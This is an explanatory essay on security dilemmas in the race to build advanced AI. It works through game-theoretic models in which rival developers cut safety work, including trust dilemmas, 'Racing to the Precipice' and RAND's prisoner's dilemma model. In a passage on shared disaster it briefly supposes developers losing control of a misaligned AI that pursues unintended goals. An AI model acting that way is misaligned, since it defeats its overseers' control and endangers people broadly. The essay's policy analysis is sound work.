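# Security dilemmas in AI races: why developers who cannot check each other's intentions cut corners on safety

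## What a security dilemma is, and when distrust makes cutting safety the best choice

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other less safe, so both end up worse off even though neither wanted a contest. The idea comes from the study of war and diplomacy. A state that fears its neighbour buys arms. The neighbour cannot tell what the first state intends, so it becomes afraid and buys arms too, and both have more to fear than before. Writers on AI policy apply the same reasoning to the companies and governments competing to build the most capable AI systems.

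An AI developer usually alarms its rivals by moving fast, and one way to move faster is to do less safety work. Testers need weeks with a finished system to find out what it does when someone misuses it or when it acts unsupervised. Looking for faults uses staff and chips that could have gone into the next system. When a test turns up behaviour that nobody understands, the careful response is to hold the system back, perhaps for months, while competitors carry on. Corner-cutting means skipping or shortening this work to develop or release a system sooner. Rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners, Miles Brundage writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues on the race to build AI that matches people across most kinds of valuable work. He expects the consequences to grow with the systems'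 abilities, from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures.

A developer may cut corners on safety because it wants to win, or because it cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting them too, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Basic game theory explains why these two cases need different remedies.

### From Herz to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep gathering power.

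This can happen without a villain, which was the main theme of the historian Herbert Butterfield, who developed a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he wrote that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, whereas a historian looking back long afterwards often finds two parties who were each half right, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, recounts that Butterfield's 1951 book held out no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome their mutual suspicion.

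Many rivals live in peace, which suggests that the dilemma is not always that strong. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked "why are we not all dead?" and looked for the conditions that make the dilemma stronger or weaker. His example of a strong dilemma is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

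Jervis singled out two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race slows. The second is whether an observer can tell attack and defence apart. If the weapons that protect a state are useless for invasion, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intentions. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

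| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably find policies that suit both. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible; peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

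Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis thought that Europe in 1914 could have been in the doubly stable case if its leaders had understood their weapons, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

Advanced AI is hard to place in this table. It looks dangerous on the second variable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. The first variable is less settled. If the first state to build a vastly superior AI could disarm the rest, attack would have the advantage and waiting would be very dangerous. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could.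 He expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible, because a defender can hide, move and multiply its weapons, and because nobody can rehearse a perfect first strike. In his view, the state that comes second is less exposed than talk of a race suggests.

### Two games that look alike

Jervis also described the problem as a game, which applies to AI more directly than the table does. Two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain (keep to the safety work) or race (drop some of it to go faster). A developer's payoff is conventionally labeled with one of four letters: R (reward) if both restrain, T (temptation) if it races alone, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it restrains alone.

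| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, the order is T > R > P > S. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a **trust dilemma**, the order is R > T > P > S. Each developer likes mutual restraint best and races only if it doubts that the other will hold back. The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but go hungry if one runs off after a rabbit.

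The two orderings differ only in whether T ranks above or below R. Jervis described this as a difference in motive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has both an offensive reason to defect, the gain from exploiting the other, and a defensive one, the fear of being exploited. In the stag hunt, only the defensive reason remains. Writers on AI disagree about which game fits. In a model from the research institute RAND, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between states is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

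Decision makers can also overlook one of the four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build one. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### How much trust is enough

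In a trust dilemma everything depends on how likely the rival is to restrain. Call that probability p. A developer that restrains can expect pR + (1 − p)S, and one that races can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what a developer throws away, on average, by racing against a rival who was in fact holding back. On the right is what it loses by holding back while the rival races. Solving for p gives the least trust at which restraint is worth it:

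p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

If R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, then p* = 4 / (2 + 4), or two-thirds. A developer that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint can expect 6 from restraint and 6.4 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent the figures are 7 and 6.8, so it shows restraint. The developer at 60 per cent cuts corners even though it prefers joint caution to any other outcome and thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

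If T rises to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the formula gives 4 / (−2 + 4) = 2, a probability of 200 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If inspectors proved that the rival was holding back, this developer would learn only that it could safely exploit that restraint. Verification, or checking that the other side is doing what it promised, helps in this case only if someone penalizes the cheating it reveals, and the penalty must reduce the cheater's payoff by more than 2.

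However, real rivals usually meet more than once, and Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely starts to resemble the stag hunt. Suppose each developer restrains for as long as the other has done so, and races for good after the first breach. A developer that races first gains 2 once (12 instead of 10) and then loses 6 in every later round (4 instead of 10). The bargain holds as long as each developer values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one, which is not demanding. But each also has to see what the other did, and there has to be a next round. The second requirement fails if a single burst of racing could settle the contest permanently.

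The formula also matches Jervis's list of what makes cooperation likelier. The required trust falls when R or S rises, or when T or P falls. He thought the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to a low S, drove the dilemma most. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. In the trust dilemma above, lowering S from 0 to −30 raises the required trust from 67 to 94 per cent, while raising S to 3 lowers it to 33 per cent. A company that would lose its backers by falling three months behind is roughly in the starving hunter's position. One with a comfortable lead can wait to see what its rivals do, much as Britain, protected by the sea, could take a calmer view of disturbances in Europe after Napoleon than Austria could.

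### Why racing does not reveal the game

Suppose a developer is certain that its rival will cheat, so p = 0. Restraint then gives it S, which is 0, and racing gives it P, which is 4. Racing is therefore the best reply in both games. It doesn't matter whether T is 8 or 12, because a developer gets T only by racing alone, and here the rival will race too.

Seeing two developers cut corners does not tell us why they do it. They could behave the same way whether both are greedy, both are frightened, or one is greedy and the other frightened. The two games lead to different behavior only when p is high: a developer in a trust dilemma slows down when it can see its rival holding back, while one in a prisoner's dilemma does not. Unfortunately, developers who cannot check on each other cannot see that restraint.

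The exception is when mutual racing is the worst outcome, so that P falls below S. The best reply to a rival who is certain to race is then to give way. Jervis identifies this as the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not stop. Someone who thinks two simultaneous reckless AI projects would make catastrophe nearly certain might well see the race this way.

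### When the disaster is shared

An AI disaster may harm far more people than just the developer responsible for it. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help would spread beyond the developer's customers. The harm would also spread beyond them if developers lost control of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals other than those they meant to give it. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it.

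Shared danger makes developers more careful, up to a point. If each developer that races in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 12 creates a risk that lowers both developers' payoffs by 3, R stays at 10, T falls to 9, S to −3, and P, where both race, to −2. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for each developer, so the game has become a trust dilemma. The threshold is one-half, meaning that restraint is the better choice for a developer that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

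But that whole change comes from the harm a racing developer does to itself. A developer faces the harm from its rival's racing whether or not it holds back, so that harm does not affect its choice. If racing endangered only the developer doing it, T would be 9, S would be 0 and P would be 1, and the threshold would still be one-half. The harm each racer does to its rival makes a failed agreement much worse (−2 instead of 1 for each side) but gives neither side any further reason to hold back on its own. Harm to everybody else is not counted at all. The result also depends on how large each developer thinks the risk is. A developer that puts the risk at 1 unit instead of 3 has a T of 11 and is still in a prisoner's dilemma, so two developers who disagree about how dangerous the technology is may be playing different games against each other.

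### Conduct, wants and the future

A developer may distrust a rival because it does not know what the rival is doing now, what the rival wants, or what the rival will do later. Inspection helps mainly with the first of these. An inspector may be able to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, or that a data centre is idle.

A rival's intentions are harder to see because they depend on its payoffs, and a rival with T = 12 that has had no chance to race alone looks just like one with T = 8. People also misjudge how their own intentions look to others. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, assured a Senate committee that only a country with guilty intentions could object to the new NATO treaty. Jervis cites the exchange as a failure of empathy, because a government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will read the other side's alarm as proof of aggression.

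Future intentions are the hardest to check because they may not have formed yet. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors and that they change their own minds. Fearon gave the problem its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calling it a commitment problem. Two sides may know everything about each other's strength and aims and still fight if one will be stronger later and cannot commit to not using that strength. The other side may then prefer to fight before that shift happens.

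Suppose two AI developers agree to pause for a year, and inspectors confirm that both comply. One spends the year buying chips, which the agreement allows, so when the pause ends it can race from a much better position than before. A rival that foresees this may refuse to sign, even though neither developer would be cheating or hiding anything.

Jervis argues that inspection still helps by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of coming danger, two benefits that make up a significant part of what a state wants from its own precautions. He also recommends splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaved before risking more.

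### Signals that cost something

A developer with good intentions cannot prove them by stating them, because a dishonest developer can as easily say the same thing. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd studies costly signals, which are more convincing because a side that wants cooperation will risk them and a side that means to exploit the other will not. His main example of success is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces without asking for matching cuts.

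Whether a gesture can distinguish an honest developer from a would-be exploiter depends on what the developer gives up. If a gesture persuades the rival to switch from racing to restraint, an honest developer, for whom racing alone is worth 8 (T = 8), gains 6, moving from 4 to 10. An exploiter (T = 12) gains 8, moving from 4 to 12. Conspicuous spending cannot separate the two, since any sum large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the honest developer. A better gesture lowers T by giving up something useful mainly for dashing ahead. If this takes 5 off the value of racing alone, the honest developer loses nothing it meant to use, and the exploiter is left with 7 from racing against 10 from restraint. Both types would then prefer to match the rival's restraint, so it hardly matters which one made the gesture. Jervis had suggested a similar sacrifice, in which the United States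 might give up some of its ability to hunt submarines to reassure the Soviet Union that Soviet retaliatory missiles were safe. The risk is that a developer that makes such a sacrifice will be in a weaker position if the rival races anyway.

### What if one side simply wants to win?

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller objected to this whole line of thought. He argued that if every state wants only security, none has much to fear from the others, and the spiral is hard to explain. If one state wants to dominate, the others are right to be afraid, and they face an ordinary conflict of aims in which arming is sensible and reassurance is a mistake. Schweller concluded that neither case is a security dilemma. A reviewer of Butterfield's book had made a gentler version of this complaint in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* in 1951, finding Butterfield's charity almost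 excessive given what bad men can do. Jervis himself gives the worst example, that of British leaders who had learnt from 1914 to avoid needless spirals and so treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

Schweller is right about any pair that contains an exploiter. His objection is weaker for pairs that do not, because neither member may know that the other is not an exploiter. Suppose that two developers have the trust-dilemma payoffs, and each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is an exploiter who will race regardless. Even if every honest developer were certain to restrain, p, the chance that the other restrains, could not exceed 60 per cent, which is below the 67 per cent threshold. Both therefore race and get 4 each instead of 10, and each has seen the other behave as an exploiter would. With these payoffs, a suspicion of more than one-third is enough to make a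 developer race, even if the suspicion is false. Kydd took a position between the two camps in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), arguing that states that really want only security can usually make this known and so seldom fight each other. How far this applies to AI developers depends on how much of their work they let outsiders see.

Motives are also usually mixed. Jervis says it is somewhat misleading to ask whether Germany in 1914 wanted expansion or merely to protect its position, since its leaders saw war as the best route to both. An AI company can likewise want to lead its market and also fear a careless competitor, which puts its T close to its R. With T at 9.5, it still prefers that everyone be careful, but it must be 89 per cent sure that its rival will be careful before it will be careful itself. With T at 10.1, it would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival would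 be careful.

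## "Racing to the Precipice": a model in which knowing more about rivals can make everyone less safe

A developer may cut corners on safety because it cannot tell what its rival intends, or because it knows exactly how close its rival is. The best-known model of the second problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety work to do. Disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

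Whether this is an argument against letting rivals look into each other's work depends on what the teams in the model learn about each other.

### The set-up

In the model, n teams race to build AI. Each team's capability c, or skill at building AI, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses, once, a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

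Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense depends on both how much a team dislikes its rival and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. A team that would hate to lose, but thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad, has an e of only 0.1.

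Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 0.5, a team with the lowest possible capability can beat a fully careful team with the highest by doing slightly less than half the safety work. If μ is 4, many capability gaps are too wide to close even by skipping all safety work.

### How the follower limits the leader's safety

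Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth less than s − Δ to the follower, because its own low safety level is now the probability of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

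(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses this limit, s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and slightly less than 0.3 by cutting enough safety to win, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5 and get just under 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

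The inequality only sets a ceiling on the leader's safety level. Lower levels could also be stable if the follower were so reckless that it would regret winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed this ambiguity by adding luck to the contest, which leaves a single equilibrium, meaning one pair of choices that neither side wants to change. As the role of luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e and the follower's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. In the example with e = 0.5, those levels are 0.6 and 0.3.

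Under the formula, the safety level is zero and disaster is certain when the teams are exactly level, even if they hardly mind losing to each other. But when enmity is low, a team with a tiny lead can be completely safe. If e is 0.01, a lead of 0.01 is enough.

### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case, in which everyone's capability is public, with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows even that. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

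If a team that knows nothing lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only added ε of risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so more capable teams are more careful. They expect to win even if they take some precautions, whereas a weak team is unlikely to win unless it takes risks.

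The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
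| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Among teams that know their own, learning about the rival usually raises the risk, but in the fourth row it cuts the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. "Racing to the Precipice" says without qualification in its abstract that more knowledge means more danger, but acknowledges in the body that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

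The other results are less surprising. A larger μ makes every setting safer, because teams gain less by cutting corners. More enmity makes every setting more dangerous, unless the risk is already zero.

Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent when teams know nothing, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know everything. In the second case, the risk rises because the average gap between the best two teams, μ/(n + 1), shrinks as more teams join.

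The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

### Why disclosure can hurt

Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 3.9 and 3.8, where the maximum is 4 and enmity is 1. If each knows only its own capability, both expect to be well ahead and choose complete safety. If they instead learn each other's capability before choosing, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 90 per cent.

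Disclosure can also make a race safer. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2. Knowing only its own middling capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 in case the other is close. If it learns that it is one point ahead, it can be completely safe.

Whether disclosure is good on average depends on which of these situations is more common. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak, because even the winner must be. As μ grows, the probability of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ for n teams, or 1/μ² for two. When capabilities are public, a dangerous outcome requires only that the second team be close behind the winner, and the probability of this shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. Disclosure therefore does relatively more harm further down each half of the table.

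### Knowing a rival's strength is not the same as checking its conduct

The information in this model is about capability. No team can inspect another's safety work or make a binding promise about its own, so the result doesn't show that verification is harmful.

Suppose some outside body could hold both teams to complete safety. Two evenly matched teams would each have an even chance of winning, worth 1 − e/2 to each of them. That is 0.5 even at maximum enmity, compared with 0 if they race. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, such an agreement would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. Both teams would still know each other's capability, and the knowledge would do no damage. (At e = 1 the follower gets 0 either way, so it would have no reason to sign.)

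Seeing the rival's conduct would not by itself stop the race, though. If two evenly matched teams could each watch the other doing complete safety work, either could still do very slightly less, win for certain, and collect almost 1 instead of 1 − e/2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the race would stop only if a breach carried a penalty, which here would have to be larger than e/2. At maximum enmity, that is half the value of winning.

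Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also suggest merging teams and favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

### Adding luck to the race

In the original model the highest score always wins, however small the margin, but research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with one in which a better score only improves the odds, and they called the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. A side that is ahead by k points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)). With a lead of 0.3 points, that probability is about 57 per cent when m is 1 and about 95 per cent when m is 10. When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win, and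 as m grows without limit, the rule approaches the one in the original model.

This changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main illustration, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer below about m = 6. At low decisiveness, a small sacrifice of safety barely changes the odds, so even closely matched rivals have little reason to make it, and a laggard that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

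For AI, then, the effect of sharing information depends largely on whether a lead of a few weeks decides who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. If they are right, telling rivals about each other's progress is useful at first but becomes dangerous when the stakes are highest. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself do harm, because developers who believe the race is decisive will act as if it is.

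Their historical evidence is thin, with one case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private knowledge. The case for a large gap and private knowledge is the missile race of the late 1950s. The American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. The case shows a government speeding up because it overestimated its rival. But the United States was actually ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 by 1961, and the authors measure danger by the number of missiles built rather than by the safety work skipped.

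### When the race has more than one round

The original model also lets each team choose its safety level only once. A real developer can change course as it learns more, and might become far more careful if it discovered that its next system was dangerous. Developers in a longer race can also wait, which the one-shot model does not allow.

In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which waiting has benefits. Two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each round whether to use it now or wait until they understand it better. A state can also choose a less powerful version than it could build, which is safer because the state understands it better.

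A laggard can be more dangerous while it is behind than after it catches up with the leader. In one set of calculations, a laggard that deploys its best version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up, it can deploy something as powerful as the leader's technology with only a 1 per cent chance of disaster. When enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk of deploying before it catches up, so the overall danger falls once the two are level. When enmity is lower or the laggard is too weak to win, it holds off, and catching up increases the overall danger.

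The same paper found that making a technology safer can backfire. At an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. A safety advance that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would stop waiting. These figures assume that the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium available, so they are roughly a best case.

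A longer race isn't necessarily safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who choose when to deploy, and the size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect their choice. If a rival is about to deploy and its disaster would hit everyone, holding back gives a player no protection, so each deploys early as though the risk were not there. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the disaster does matter, because a team's own precautions change how likely it is and because fear of it lowers e. Which model fits better depends on whether a developer thinks its own precautions affect the chance of disaster.

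### When a leader can buy restraint

Repeated play also lets developers make bargains that hold without an enforcer. *The IAEA Solution*, another draft, by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A leader and a laggard are heading for a breakthrough an unknown distance away. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. In return, the laggard does no research of its own, which also halves the number of developers who might cause an accident. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on.

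For the deal to work, the laggard has to be far enough behind to prefer a steady supply of discoveries to its own chance of winning, and the leader has to feel threatened enough to share them. When minor advances are valuable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, both conditions can hold only over a middle range of gaps, a pattern called the Goldilocks effect. In one example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

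Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. If losing is made less bad in the same example, the laggard becomes willing to give way at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share at all.

If the leader pays the laggard in cash not to race, Fearon's commitment problem returns. The gap grows while the laggard stands still, and eventually the leader can stop paying without risking a race. A laggard that foresees this will break the deal before the gap gets that wide, and a leader that foresees the break may never offer the deal. Sharing discoveries instead avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing.

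The bargain can hold even when monitoring is poor. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and severe. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them, such as one every few rounds. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share when a discovery is due. The laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating, so the bargain may collapse even if neither side cheated.

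Stafford and Trager argue that information does more good in a race like this, because each side needs some idea of what the other is doing before it can respond with rewards or punishments. They also attribute the harm in the 2013 model to the unrealistic assumption that teams know exactly what it takes to outdo each other and that doing slightly more wins everything. A more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also suggests that information can help. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

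However, the laggard gives up the main prize under this bargain, and the leader still builds the transformative system. The model does not include a separate choice of how much safety work to do, so we cannot use it to predict whether a leader freed from competition would spend its extra time on safety.

### The price of safety and the size of the prize

The model assumes that each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Changing that rate would only rescale the effect of a lead. If complete safety lowered the score by half a point, a lead of 0.3 would work like a lead of 0.6 does now. The assumption that the relationship is a straight line is more doubtful. Some precautions lower the score very little, and some make a product better, since customers have little use for a system that ignores their instructions. A leader could keep those precautions however close its rival was.

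The 2013 model's results depend heavily on how much risk it assigns to a team that takes no precautions. It assumes such a team is certain to cause a disaster, whereas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the risk in the 2013 model were capped at 15 per cent, two evenly matched teams would face that risk instead of certain disaster. A lead of 0.15 would also be enough for complete safety at any level of enmity, because the follower could not cut enough corners to catch up.

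The model's other big simplification is that there is only one winner. In many markets the company that comes second still makes money, which lowers e. Developers could also lower it on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e is 1, the promised share is half, and firms rate a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a leader that is ahead by 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. This works only if the firms believe that the winner will pay, and a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to refuse.

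But more than one developer may finish, and any that does can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, and found that everyone then does less safety work, because each side's precautions set back only that side in the race, while its rival gets part of the benefit. When nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is at its maximum and both sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it had enough slack to be completely safe anyway.

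## RAND's model: when racing pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on four quantities: the value of coming first, the value of coming second, how much racing improves the odds of coming first, and how much danger it adds.

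### Two countries and one prize

The players are two countries, such as the United States and China, that are each trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated one (racing). Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The model assumes that governments steer companies, so it doesn't treat companies as separate players.

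The payoffs depend on four symbols:

- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is what the other country gets, mainly by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country that restrains still comes first against a rival that races. It lies between 0 and ½. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of the added danger, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries bear it if either of them races.

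Against a rival that restrains, racing lifts a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − x. Before counting the danger, that is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows one case where the condition holds and one where it fails.

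| Outcome for one country | Formula | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |
| It restrains alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, yet if both countries race, each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. When c is 40, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Holding back is then better only if a country is sure enough that its rival will hold back too. The threshold is the gain from racing divided by c, here 24/40, or 60 per cent. If c were 200, the threshold would be only 12 per cent.

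The size of the danger doesn't affect a country's choice once it is certain that its rival will race. The country will bear c whether or not it races, so racing is better by 24 in both columns.

Abraham and colleagues put no numbers on the four quantities and don't estimate how often the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. But since x and B are both above zero, the gain from racing is always less than half of A, the value of winning. The game therefore cannot be a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from the danger is at least half of A.

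### A race that could end in any round

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI, with both earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country has to pick one pace for the whole race, these returns can make restraint worthwhile even when c is only 10. Racing alone is better by 14 once AGI arrives (74 instead of 60), so restraint has to earn at least 14 more than racing before then. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns, so restraint has to earn about 1.6 more per round. With a 50 per cent chance, they can expect only one round, so it has to earn 14 more per round. Restraint may not earn more at all, since a country that releases products faster could easily have higher returns before AGI arrives.

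The countries are more likely to hold back if they can respond to each other. Suppose, as in the earlier repeated game, that a breach makes both race permanently. If we ignore the interim returns, a country that breaks the arrangement gets better odds for one round but exposes itself to the danger for the rest of the race. With c at 10, a country does worse by cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42 per cent (10/24).

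This depends on catching the breach quickly. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cheating that is discovered after one round gains 4.8 on average, which is less than the loss of 10. If it stays hidden for three rounds, it gains 11.7, which is more than the loss. Abraham and colleagues expect mistrust to persist, even when both sides would gain from cooperation, unless they can share information and check each other's conduct.

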